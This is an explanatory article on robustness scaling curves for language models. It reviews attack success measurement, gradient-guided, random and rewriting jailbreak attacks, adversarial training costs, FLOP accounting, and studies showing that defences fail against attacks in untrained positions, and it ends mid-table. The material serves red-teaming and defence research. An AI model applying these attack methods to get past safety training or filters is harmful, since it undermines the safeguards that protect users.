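# Fitting and extrapolating robustness scaling curves for language models

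## What robustness scaling curves are and what they are used to predict

A robustness scaling curve relates how often attacks on a language model succeed to the model's size, the compute its developer uses to harden it, or the compute an attacker uses to break it. Researchers measure attack success at several values of one of these quantities, fit a formula to the measurements, and extrapolate to values that nobody has tried. Developers can test an existing model directly, but they need the extrapolated curve to estimate how often attacks will succeed against a model they haven't built yet.

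### Attacks and how researchers count them

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input that makes the model fail at something it otherwise does properly. For example, an attacker might add ten meaningless tokens to the end of a junk email so that a spam filter built on a language model passes it as legitimate, although a human reader would still recognize it as junk. Attackers of chatbots usually try to get an answer to a harmful request that the model normally refuses, and a successful attack of this kind is called a jailbreak. A threat model specifies what the attacker can change, what they can see, and what resources they can use. Adding ten tokens to an email with full access to the model's internals falls under a different threat model from writing freely in a public chat window, and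 a success rate measured under one is a poor guide to the other.

The basic measurement is the attack success rate. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) defines it for classifiers as the share of examples the model labeled correctly before the attack that it labels wrongly afterward. If a filter mislabels 20 of 100 emails before an attack, and the attack flips 40 of the other 80, the attack success rate is 50%. Counting the 20 original mistakes as well would make a small, weak model look fragile merely because it is bad at the task.

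Attack success is harder to measure for chatbots because no simple program can check whether a reply amounts to harmful help. Researchers usually use another model, called a judge, to classify the responses. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models, 66 of which reported an attack success rate, and then ran eight automatic evaluators on identical outputs. On the same 520 responses from Llama-3, the rate was 1.9% with one evaluator and 7.7% with another. These two evaluators also ranked Llama-3 and its predecessor in opposite orders for ease of attack, while human labels showed little difference between the models. Part of the gap came from one evaluator flagging Llama-3's refusals because they mentioned bombs. If larger models word their refusals differently, such errors can vary with model size and by themselves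 produce a trend in the fitted curve.

Three types of attack recur in this literature.

- Gradient-guided search needs the model's internals. The attacker computes how small changes to the input would push the model towards failure, tries the promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. The standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG.
- Random or repeated sampling works without such guidance. The attacker tries random strings, stock templates or the same request again and again until something gets through.
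- Rewriting by another language model puts a second model in the attacker's seat, where it reads the target's reply and drafts a new version of the request.

Attack methods differ widely in how much computation they need, which a success rate "after ten tries" does not show. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counted the arithmetic operations each method needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests against a chat model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). Gradient search took about 400 trillion operations per request, rewriting about 39 trillion, and randomly chosen templates about 23 trillion.

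Careful studies measure an attacker's effort in floating-point operations (FLOP). Attack compute is the number of FLOP the attacker uses, per input unless stated otherwise. To compare models of different sizes, researchers often divide attack compute by the compute used in the model's pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. For a model pretrained with 10^21 FLOP, an attack of 10^15 FLOP is equal to a millionth of pretraining compute.

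Defenders use compute mostly for adversarial training, in which they attack the model, add the attacked examples with their correct answers to the training data, train the model, and repeat. In the version that Howe and colleagues used, each round adds 200 newly attacked examples to a growing pool, and the model then trains on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from clean data. Each round's attacks target the model as it stands after the previous round, so the defender has to search for new attacks every time. Defence compute includes those searches as well as the training.

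### Power laws, and why people hoped for one here

Nearly every graph in this field has logarithmic axes because model sizes and compute budgets range over many factors of ten. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios, so models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters are evenly spaced, even though the second increase in parameters is ten times as large as the first.

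A power law is a relation of the form L = A·X^(−α), where X is the resource, A sets the overall level and α is the exponent. Every tenfold increase in X multiplies L by the same factor, 10^(−α), so the relation is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set the pattern for all this work in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss fell as a power law in model size, in the amount of training data and in training compute, with some trends spanning more than seven factors of ten. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next, so lower is better. The exponent for model size was about 0.076, which means that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95 and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. Halving the loss through size alone would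 take a model roughly 9,000 times larger. The improvement is slow but regular, so a planner can fit the line on cheap models and use it to predict the loss of an expensive one.

Kaplan and colleagues noted that the line must flatten before the loss reaches zero. The usual remedy is an extra constant, as in the form that Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give:

L(X) = L∞ + A·X^(−α)

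Here L∞ is the loss that remains however large X becomes, and only the loss above it follows the straight line. The fit describes only the range that was measured. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such a law as "a local empirical model" because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

If attack success fell along a straight line with scale, a developer could attack a series of small models of increasing size and calculate the size or training budget at which the rate becomes tolerable. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an early report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) hoped to find such a relationship but found no clean formula like those known for loss. One reason they offered is that attack success rates saturate near 0 and 1.

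### Why a success rate is harder to extend than a loss

A rate must lie between 0 and 1, but a straight line fitted to it eventually predicts values outside that range. The common fix is to fit the line to the logit, the logarithm of the odds p/(1−p). In base ten, a rate of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has about 0.95 and 99% about 2. The logit stretches differences near 0 and 1, so going from 1% to 2% moves it by 0.31, while going from 50% to 51% moves it by less than 0.02. This suits attack success rates, because going from 1% to 2% doubles the number of successful attacks. Researchers now fit ordinary benchmark scores with logits too. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits a power law to the logit of accuracy after subtracting a floor, and reports that the result resembles an S-shaped curve fitted to the raw score.

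Using the logit keeps forecasts within the permitted range but does not show which curve is right. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a straight line against the logarithm of compute and an S-shaped curve both fitted the measured scores on reasoning benchmarks well, but they diverged beyond the measured data. Which one extrapolated better varied with the training run and the benchmark.

The same problem can arise with attack success rates. Suppose the rate has a floor of 2% plus an excess that halves with each tenfold increase in model size, giving 50%, 26%, 14% and 8% at four sizes. A pure power law fits all four points to within about one percentage point. Five tenfold steps beyond the largest model, however, the power law predicts about 0.4%, while the actual rate is 2.2%. Two curves that fit the same four measurements closely can therefore give forecasts that differ more than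 fivefold. Measurement noise adds further uncertainty. Four successes in 200 attempts is a rate of 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8% to 5%.

Scoring answers as right or wrong also discards information contained in the probabilities. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual multiple-choice questions across five model families. On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they measured that probability relative to those of the wrong answers, the share fell to about 40%, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. They did not study attacks, but an attack on a classifier succeeds when a wrong label becomes more probable than the right one,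 so the same problem very likely applies.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 benchmark tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. By contrast, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a power law to the logarithm of accuracy and predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more training compute to within about 2 percentage points on average. That is a real success, though it covers less than a tenfold increase in compute. Their formula also assumes that accuracy approaches 100% as compute grows without limit. This is a fair assumption for a benchmark of answerable questions, but applied to attacks it would mean assuming that attack success goes to zero, which is one of the things robustness curves are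 meant to test.

### Four questions that need different curves

The simplest question is whether attack success falls as models get larger. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of this with human attackers. The AI company Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers talk with models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and try to make them behave badly, which produced 38,961 attacks. The crowdworkers attacked four kinds of model: a plain one, one instructed to be helpful and harmless, one that generated sixteen replies and offered only the least harmful, and one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between replies. By an automatic harmlessness score, only the last kind became harder to attack as size increased, while the others showed a flat trend.

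By the attackers' own ratings of their success, there was no clear trend with size for any of them. When reviewers re-rated a sample of the conversations, agreement on which attacks had succeeded was poor to fair (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Three sizes are also too few to distinguish one curve from another, and about 80% of the attacks came from some 50 people whose effort could not be measured in FLOP. Still, the study suggests that the effect of size depends on the safety training used with it.

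A second question is whether attack success against a fixed model falls as defence compute increases. The answer can differ from the answer to the first question, and it depends on the unit used to measure defence. Howe and colleagues found that larger models need fewer attacked examples to reach a given robustness but more computation.

A floor is a nonzero attack success rate that remains however much the defender's side grows while the attacker's budget stays the same. A ceiling is a success rate below 100% that an attack does not exceed however large its budget. A floor of 0.1% would probably not show up in a test of a few hundred requests, but about a thousand of every million attacks would still succeed.

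The last question is whether attacking ever requires more investment than defending when both budgets vary. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) addresses this question for conflict in general. The paper models the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D, and examines how the balance changes as both grow. The balance can change with scale. For example, an attacker can go around a wall that covers half a border, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much.

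In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, a system has ten undiscovered flaws, each side finds flaws at random in proportion to its effort, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. To find one usable flaw on average, the attacker needs about 1.1 units of effort against a defender who uses 1, 2 units against a defender who uses 5, and 10 units against a defender who uses 9. These pairs lie on an equal-success line, the set of defence and attack efforts that give the same attack success. On logarithmic axes, the line's slope is below 1 at first, so the attacker can match a doubling of defence with less than a doubling of attack. The slope passes 1 when the defender has found half the flaws, and from there the advantage shifts to the defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

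Robustness researchers draw the same kind of line for language models and look for a crossing point, the model size or compute at which attacking starts to require as many resources as defending, either in total or for each further doubling. The slopes were below 1 on the models that Howe and colleagues tested. In the software example, extending a straight line from only the early measurements would have wrongly predicted a permanent advantage for the attacker. The reversal in that example depends on a finite stock of flaws that the defender can exhaust, and it is far from clear that a language model's weaknesses run out in the same way.

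## The experiments behind the best-known curves

The best-known robustness curves for language models come from a single set of experiments. Howe and colleagues first posted *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* in July 2024, revised it several times, and published it at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They varied model size, attack compute and defence compute on the same tasks. Earlier work on language models had mostly tested attacks against models of one size with one defence, so nobody could compare how much attackers and defenders each gained from a tenfold increase in effort.

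### Models, tasks and attacks

Most of the results concern Pythia, a family of ten models that its developers pretrained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, so that researchers could study the effect of size with little else changing. The models have nominal sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. To turn them into classifiers, Howe and colleagues replaced the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a small layer that chooses between two labels. This removes nearly half of the smallest model's parameters, so the sizes in their graphs run from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion. They also tested Qwen2.5, a more recent and more capable family, at five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 provides a less controlled test of the effect of size because its developers put the models through several further stages of training and did not release the training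 data.

Each classifier went through 20,000 examples of its task three times. There were six such tasks.

| Task | What the model decides | Accuracy before attack, smallest and largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email junk? | 98.0%, 99.0% |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1%, 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch | Do two strings match? | 99.5%, 99.5% |
| WordLength | Is the first word longer than the second? | 87.6%, 96.0% |
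| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful? | 60.9%, 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless? | 59.4%, 68.8% |

The accuracies are the lowest across repeated training runs. On Helpful and Harmless, the models do only slightly better than chance, and a decision that a model barely got right is easy to flip. Howe and colleagues therefore ran the gradient-guided search for only two iterations on these two tasks and on WordLength when they compared model sizes, and for ten on the other three tasks. This keeps the attack success rates away from 0 and 100%, but a 40% rate on Helpful and a 40% rate on Spam describe attacks of different strength, so only the trend within each task is informative.

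The seventh task, StrongREJECT, gives harmful requests to instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models rather than testing a classifier. An attack succeeds if, according to a judge model, the target answers a request it refused before the attack.

All three attacks add a short string to the end of the input. RandomToken tries random strings of ten tokens until one works or the budget runs out. GCG, the gradient-guided search, also uses ten tokens. Howe and colleagues ran it separately on each input, which makes it much stronger than searching for one string that works on every input. BEAST, which needs no gradients, builds a string of 25 tokens piece by piece and keeps the candidates that push the model furthest towards the wrong answer. Howe and colleagues ran BEAST at weaker and faster settings than its inventors had used for jailbreaks.

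An added string could in principle change the right answer, and the model would then be correct to change its label. Two of the tasks are built so that this can't happen, and Howe and colleagues checked a random sample from the others by hand.

### Size without any defence

Among models without adversarial training, the effect of size on robustness depended heavily on the task. On IMDB, GCG flipped almost 100% of the reviews that the smallest Pythia model had classified correctly, but under 20% for the largest. On Spam, the model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than the one with 123.7 million. Size made no visible difference on WordLength. The Spam and WordLength curves therefore don't support extrapolating from IMDB alone to conclude that larger models will be robust.

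The Qwen2.5 results were equally mixed. Larger models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and the result on Helpful was unclear. Differences between sizes were smaller than in Pythia, partly because the range of sizes is narrower. Howe and colleagues also suspect that small Qwen2.5 models gained some robustness because larger models wrote much of their training data, though nobody has tested this.

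Part of the irregularity is due to chance. In their 2024 report, Howe and colleagues took several checkpoints from the last 3% of pretraining for each Pythia model up to about a billion parameters, fine-tuned each one on the task and attacked it. Checkpoints of the same size are almost the same model, yet among the larger sizes their attack success rates varied widely. Differences between checkpoints, together with randomness in fine-tuning, could outweigh the effect of doubling model size and sometimes that of a tenfold increase. Their explanation is that training can end in many solutions that work equally well on clean text, only some of which resist attacks. Pythia's developers pretrained each size only once, so every point on the size curve partly reflects chance in a single pretraining run. Repeating the fine-tuning with new random seeds, as the later paper does at least three times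 per size, averages out only the variation that comes from fine-tuning.

A more recent test on a different kind of model also suggests that size alone is a poor guide to robustness. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers three reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's replies. They have 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and as far as is known, none had gone through adversarial training. Attacks that insert sentences into a reply succeeded more often on larger models, but across all attacks the middle model was generally the most robust. Three sizes cannot establish a trend in either direction. However, these are strong models trained on 26 million comparisons, so weak training is unlikely to explain why the larger ones weren't consistently more robust.

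StrongREJECT was the exception, with each larger Qwen2.5 model harder to attack than the one below it. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training that these models, unlike the classifiers, had already received. Before any attack, the smallest model refused only 56% of the harmful requests and the largest refused 98%, so their attack success rates cover different sets of requests. The smallest model presumably refused the most blatant ones, which would make it look more robust than it is. The real effect of size would then be larger than the graph shows.

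### What more attack compute buys

The curves for attacker compute are much smoother than the curves for model size. For every model and every attack, the success rate rose steadily as the attacker used more compute. Larger Pythia models needed more iterations of the search to reach a given success rate, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed about the same number. In both families, larger models always took more FLOP to attack, since every iteration runs the target model and a larger model needs more compute to run.

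It is less clear whether extra attack compute raises the success rate less against a larger model. To test this, Howe and colleagues fitted a straight line for each model, relating the logit of attack success to the logarithm of attack compute (measured as a fraction of pretraining compute). A slope of 1 means that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of success by ten, for instance from 9% to 50%. They then fitted a second line to show how these slopes change with model size. The table gives the change in slope for each tenfold increase in size, where a negative change favors the defender. The number in brackets is R², the share of the variation in slopes that size accounts for (1 would be a perfect fit).

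| Task | Pythia, GCG | Pythia, BEAST | Qwen2.5, GCG | Qwen2.5, BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | −0.08 (0.09) | +0.14 (0.25) | −0.46 (0.33) | +0.25 (0.32) |
| IMDB | −0.42 (0.78) | – | – | – |
| Helpful | −0.33 (0.80) | – | – | – |
| Harmless | −0.24 (0.18) | −0.09 (0.06) | +0.11 (0.04) | −0.24 (0.47) |
| PasswordMatch | −0.02 (0.00) | – | – | – |
| WordLength | +0.07 (0.02) | – | – | – |

Eight of the twelve numbers are negative, so the sign mostly favors larger models. But size accounts for more than half of the variation in only two cases, IMDB and Helpful with GCG on Pythia. Most of the other trends can't be confidently distinguished from no trend. The Qwen2.5 columns rest on four or five models each, and Howe and colleagues warn that for one entry, Harmless with GCG, larger models appear better protected in the graph but the fitted line has the opposite sign. On Spam, the task behind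 their headline figure, the attack gains almost as much from extra compute against large Pythia models as against small ones, and with BEAST it seems to gain slightly more against the large ones.

In these graphs, the team rescaled the 11.6-billion-parameter model's numbers for Spam by hand, because a bug in the code sometimes undercounted the compute of attacks on that model. The adjustment is reasonable because every Pythia model was pretrained on the same amount of text, so a fixed number of attack iterations should use about the same fraction of pretraining compute at every size.

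### What adversarial training buys

The mix of the 1,000 training examples changes between rounds, which affects how to read the curves. The first round uses 200 attacked examples and 800 clean ones. The attacked share reaches 80% by the fourth round and stays there. Sampling favors attacked examples that are recent or that the model still gets wrong.

The attack used in training also gets stronger, from about 8 GCG iterations at the beginning to 64 at the end, because an attack of fixed strength soon almost never succeeds against a model that has trained on it. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for 5 to keep total compute roughly similar across sizes.

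This defence worked well against the attack used in training. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually held steady or improved. The defence also worked against 128 iterations of GCG, twice the most used in training. On Spam, an attacker using a millionth of pretraining compute on an email succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used only a hundred-thousandth of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

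Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given success rate, but more FLOP, because each round takes more compute. They may need fewer rounds partly because they train on harder examples. By the end of its fifth round, the largest model has trained against 64-iteration attacks, while the smallest, whose schedule runs for 60 rounds, has trained against attacks of at most about 13 iterations. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because in the 2024 report Howe and colleagues trained models of up to about a billion parameters for the same number of rounds at every size, and the larger ones still improved faster.

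*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) has since quantified both parts of the finding, using the measurements that Howe and colleagues released. Canale publicly registered the method and decision rule before looking at the outcomes, which prevents an analyst from choosing a fit because of the result it gives. Canale estimated the defence compute needed to bring the success rate of a 128-iteration GCG attack to 10% or less and keep it there at the next evaluation, without losing more than two points of clean accuracy. The data for Spam cover eight Pythia sizes, up to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs each.

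All 16 runs reached the target, and the compute they needed grew as the 0.60 power of model size, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. The number of training examples they needed fell, scaling as the −0.42 power of model size. A model ten times as large needed about four times the compute and about 40% as many examples. Pretraining compute grows tenfold over the same step, so the compute needed to reach the target fell as a share of pretraining compute, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The compute exponents for the other three tasks were 0.35 for IMDB, 0.40 for PasswordMatch and 0.49 for WordLength, although the WordLength estimate was too uncertain to support a conclusion under the registered rule.

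Large models are therefore less compute-efficient, but they use less compute relative to pretraining. Which of these matters depends on whether a developer's safety budget grows with the pretraining budget.

Canale notes that the uneven training schedule is a problem here too. Small models go through many rounds of slowly strengthening attacks, which probably inflates their costs and makes cost appear to grow more slowly with model size than it does. A fit to only the four smallest models, which share one schedule, gives an exponent of 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to be conclusive. Weak evidence (p = 0.06) also suggests that the cost curve steepens as models grow. If it does, extending the fitted line to much larger models would underestimate their cost.

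### Attacks that the model did not train on

Developers can train only against attacks they know about, so Howe and colleagues took models trained to resist one attack and tested them with a different one. They first changed the attack method, then the position of the added string.

Training models against GCG, a strong attack, also made them more robust to BEAST, a weaker one. This held at every size in both families, and their robustness to BEAST was still increasing when training stopped. The gain against BEAST was roughly proportional to the gain against GCG, so model size gave no additional benefit.

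Training on a weak attack helped much less against a strong one. Training with RandomToken cut GCG's success rate on small Pythia models from above 95% to below 75%, but large models gained little. Howe and colleagues suggest that small models, which start from near-total failure, can improve by learning something crude, such as that some inputs end in odd strings, while large models start with a lower attack success rate and need to see more sophisticated attacks to improve. Canale's reanalysis also found that the benefit was limited. No model trained with RandomToken got below the 10% target against GCG at any level of defence compute in the data, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. This defence therefore has no curve of the compute needed to meet the target that could be extrapolated.

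The team had found the reverse in the 2024 report. It had also trained Pythia models with RandomToken and tested them with GCG, but only the larger models benefited. The test attack was far weaker, at 10 iterations, and the training recipe was different. Perhaps large models learn something from random strings that stops a brief search but not a long one. The apparent effect of size on transfer changed direction between two versions of one project, which is a good reason not to extrapolate it.

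The position tests began with what the paper calls an infix attack, in which GCG places its string 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end. On Spam, larger Pythia models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. Task difficulty also mattered, as the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model handled the infix attack on Spam but not on the harder Harmless task.

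When the team moved the string to the start of the text, adversarial training gave no reliable protection at any model size tested. This prefix attack takes a lot of compute, because a change at the start of a text forces the model to recompute everything after it, so the team ran the test only once per size and only up to 2.6 billion parameters. A larger model might have done better. Still, the failure fits the 2024 report's guess that these models learn something like "if the last ten tokens look fishy, ignore them". Such a rule would also work against a string near the end, but not against one at the beginning. An attack success rate below 5% after adversarial training may therefore mean only that the model resists strings in the position where it saw them during training.

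### The 2% lines

The headline figure combines the attack and defence measurements for Pythia on Spam. For each saved stage of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues recorded the success rate of GCG after every iteration and interpolated between iterations to estimate when it reached 2%. They converted this into attack compute per email and plotted it against the defence compute spent up to that stage, both as fractions of pretraining compute. The points for one model trace an equal-success line, which shows how much compute the attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time as the defender trains longer.

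On logarithmic axes, every one of these lines had a slope below 1, so for any fixed model size in the study, attack success goes up if both sides double their compute. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attacker used a method or a position that the training had not covered.

The lines of larger models also lie higher and further to the left. When the defender uses the same fraction of pretraining compute, an attacker needs a larger fraction to break a larger model. Howe and colleagues argue that this shift matters more in the long run than the slope of any single line. If the shift continues, sufficiently large models would take more compute to attack than to defend, even though each line taken alone favors the attacker.

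The first finding has stronger support than the second. The slopes are below 1 at all nine sizes in the figure, which ends at 6.7 billion parameters and leaves out the largest Pythia model. The team read the upward shift off the graph, without fitting a formula to it or estimating the model size at which defence would overtake attack. They write only that defence "could eventually" gain the advantage if the trend continues.

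Another of their results makes the shift harder to interpret. They report that models of all sizes improve at similar rates during adversarial training, so large models keep any head start they had but do not extend it. This finding is weaker than the paper's conclusion that adversarial training becomes more and more effective as models grow. A line can sit higher simply because the model was harder to attack before adversarial training, and the results without defence show that larger models don't reliably have that head start. The sizes also differed less from one another after adversarial training in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, the older family, so the evidence for the shift comes mainly from Pythia.

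The method of drawing the lines may also be slightly biased against the defender. If GCG never reaches 2% within its allotted iterations, the interpolation returns no value, so that stage of training contributes no point. The missing stages are the most robust ones, and leaving them out could make a line look flatter than it is, although nobody has worked out by how much.

### Why classifiers, and what they leave out

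Howe and colleagues gave two reasons for working mainly with classifiers. First, a label is either right or wrong, so they needed no judge to decide whether an attack had succeeded. Second, even very small models can classify well. The 7.6-million-parameter model classifies 98% of emails correctly, so it is meaningful to measure how an attack affects it. Among the chat models, only those with 3 billion parameters or more refused over 90% of harmful requests before any attack. In a study of refusals, the competent models in this family would have spanned less than a factor of ten in size. The classifiers span more than a factor of 1,000, which is a large advantage for curve fitting. Classifiers are also useful in practice, since many companies rely on them to filter what goes into and comes out of a chatbot.

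The drawback is that none of the defence curves was measured on a chatbot. The team adversarially trained only classifiers, and for StrongREJECT they attacked Qwen2.5 models as released. All of the 2% lines, the rounds-versus-FLOP comparison and the transfer results thus come from models that choose between two labels. An attacker of a chatbot needs a whole reply that is both willing and useful, rather than one wrong label, and can work towards it by rephrasing the request or building it up over a conversation, neither of which the study includes. It is unclear whether these differences make chatbots' curves steeper or flatter.

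Other evidence on chatbots does little to fill the gap because it concerns only model size. Canale's survey of published trends cites two such results. The HarmBench study found no link between size and resistance to jailbreaks within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In work on jailbreaks that fill the prompt with many examples of bad behavior, fewer examples were enough to jailbreak larger models. For the relation between attack compute and adversarial-training compute across sizes, Canale cites only Howe and colleagues.

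Their study also provides little evidence on defences other than adversarial training. Developers commonly add separate filters, and Howe and colleagues tried a simple one that flags text a language model finds improbable. They compared 21 inputs before and after a BEAST attack. The attack made the least probable passage even less probable in only 2 inputs and raised the average improbability in 9. Ordinary inputs already varied so much that any cutoff would have blocked many harmless texts or let many attacks through. They also note that finding training examples with GCG takes a lot of compute. Newer methods, which search the model's internal activations instead of its input text, would reduce the defender's compute and might change the slopes.

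The 2024 report listed several extensions, including attacks written by another language model, a separate classifier trained to detect attacked inputs, and tests on the largest commercial systems. The published paper included none of these three, but it did add BEAST, the Qwen2.5 family and the StrongREJECT test.

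## Putting attack effort and defence effort on one scale

The 2% lines compare the compute an attacker uses on a single email with the compute the defender uses on a filter that checks every later email. Expressing both as fractions of pretraining compute makes them look comparable. Depending on the unit and the assumed number of attacks, the same measurements can show an advantage for either side.

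### Iterations and queries

Attack papers usually report effort as a number of tries. This works for comparing runs of the same attack, but not different attacks. On Spam, Howe and colleagues gave GCG 10 iterations per email and RandomToken 1,280. Each RandomToken iteration runs the model once, whereas each GCG iteration computes a gradient and then runs the model on 128 candidate strings. The two attacks therefore used about the same amount of computation.

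People who attack a commercial chatbot can't count its operations, because they don't know its size, but they can count their calls to it. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fair ASR* that calls should be the main unit for such attacks. Real attackers also tend to run short of access, since providers limit the rate of calls and suspend accounts that send suspicious requests. Even with calls as the common unit, the ranking of attacks depends on how many calls each is allowed. When the team gave eleven attacks equal numbers of calls to Llama-3.1-8B, a rewriting attack had a success rate of 60.5% after 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for a repeated-sampling attack. After 100 calls, the repeated-sampling attack was ahead, with 96.0% to the rewriting attack's 91.5%.

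Counting calls to the target model leaves out the attacker's other computation. One rewriting attack in the same tests needed only 3.9 calls per request on average, but it ran its own rewriting model many times before calling the target. He, Wen and colleagues report those runs separately because an attacker can't trade one resource freely for the other. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a benchmark of published attacks, instead measures tokens per query. This captures more of the work, although it counts a token from a small model the same as one from a large model.

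The choice of unit can change which attack takes the least effort. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) analyzes an attacker who can either try a new wording of a request or ask for another reply to an old one. If both count as equal effort, trying a new wording is always the better choice. But if effort is measured in FLOP, another reply takes less than a new wording, because the model can reuse its stored processing of the prompt. When processing a prompt takes as much compute as generating one reply, the attacker needs the least compute with about four replies per wording.

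### Counting operations

The usual rules for counting FLOP come from Kaplan and colleagues. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes.

- A forward pass, in which the model reads text and computes its output, costs about 2ND, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token.
- A backward pass, which computes gradients, costs about 4ND.
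- Training needs both passes and costs about 6ND.

Each Pythia model was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, so its pretraining compute in FLOP is about 1.8 × 10^12 times its parameter count, or 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP for a model with a billion parameters.

Researchers disagree only on the rule for the backward pass. Half of its compute goes to carrying the error signal back through the layers, and half to calculating how each parameter should change. An attacker changes the input, not the parameters, so only the first half is necessary. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, therefore count the backward pass as 2ND, while Howe and colleagues count the full 4ND. Ehghaghi and colleagues count GCG's gradient step as 6ND to allow for overheads. The choice hardly matters for GCG, because running the 128 candidates takes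 far more compute than the gradient. It does matter for searches that use one forward and one backward pass per step, where counting the backward pass as 4ND instead of 2ND raises the compute for each step by 50%.

The same rules apply to both parts of defence compute, the training and the search for attacked examples. Howe and colleagues estimated each part by recording how many passes each round used. In one round with their settings, the model trains on 1,000 examples at 6 operations per parameter and token, or 6,000 in total. The search attacks 200 examples, and each GCG iteration takes about 262 operations per parameter and token. The search therefore uses about 70 times as much compute as the training with 8 iterations per example, and about 560 times as much with 64. These ratios assume a full pass for every candidate. The team's code stored results for the unchanged text in front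 of the added string, which narrows the gap, but by a rough estimate the search still uses most of the compute.

A defender who finds attacked examples with less compute can therefore cut nearly all of the compute used in training. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, did this by shifting the numerical vectors that represent the input tokens instead of searching for actual tokens. Compared with R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG attacks, each attacked example took about 128 times fewer passes through the model, and the whole training took 299 times fewer. The resulting models also resisted attacks made of real text, but the team tested only 40 harmful requests. Even if no attack succeeded on those 40, the true success rate could be several percent.

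He, Lin and colleagues compared methods of both kinds on classifiers. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, their version of R2D2 used 3,750 trillion FLOP per training example of 512 tokens. By the 6ND rule, training accounts for only about 25 trillion of that. Latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal activations, used 167 trillion, less by a factor of 22. GCG succeeded 58% of the time against the R2D2 model and 2% of the time against the model with latent adversarial training. More rounds might have improved R2D2, so the comparison is not final.

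Only the defender can save compute this way, because the attacker of a deployed model has to send real text. A defence curve measured with GCG therefore reflects the compute used by one search method, and a better method could shift the curve by a factor of ten or more without changing how much compute the attacker needs.

### What three attacks cost in FLOP

Ehghaghi and colleagues applied the same rules to attacks on chat models, as did Wang and colleagues in 2026. The risk-compute curve from Ehghaghi and colleagues has an attack's average FLOP per request on one axis and the share of harmful requests on which it has succeeded on the other. They calculated both values for each budget up to ten steps, and stopped counting compute for a request once the attack on it had succeeded. Their main summary figure is the average compute at the smallest budget where the attack has succeeded on at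 least half of the requests. If an attack doesn't reach 50% within ten steps, they record this figure as infinite, although a longer run might have reached it.

The three attacks pay for different things at each step.

- The template attack pays for the target's reply and for a judge to read it.
- The rewriting attack pays for the same two things plus a run of the 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites the request.
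- The gradient attack, GCG, pays for the reply and the judge plus the equivalent of 131 forward passes over the prompt.

The table gives the average compute, in trillions of FLOP (TFLOPs), needed to reach 50% success on the 200 requests of the HarmBench benchmark. Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of its training.

| Target | Gradient | Rewriting | Templates |
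|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, pretrained only | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
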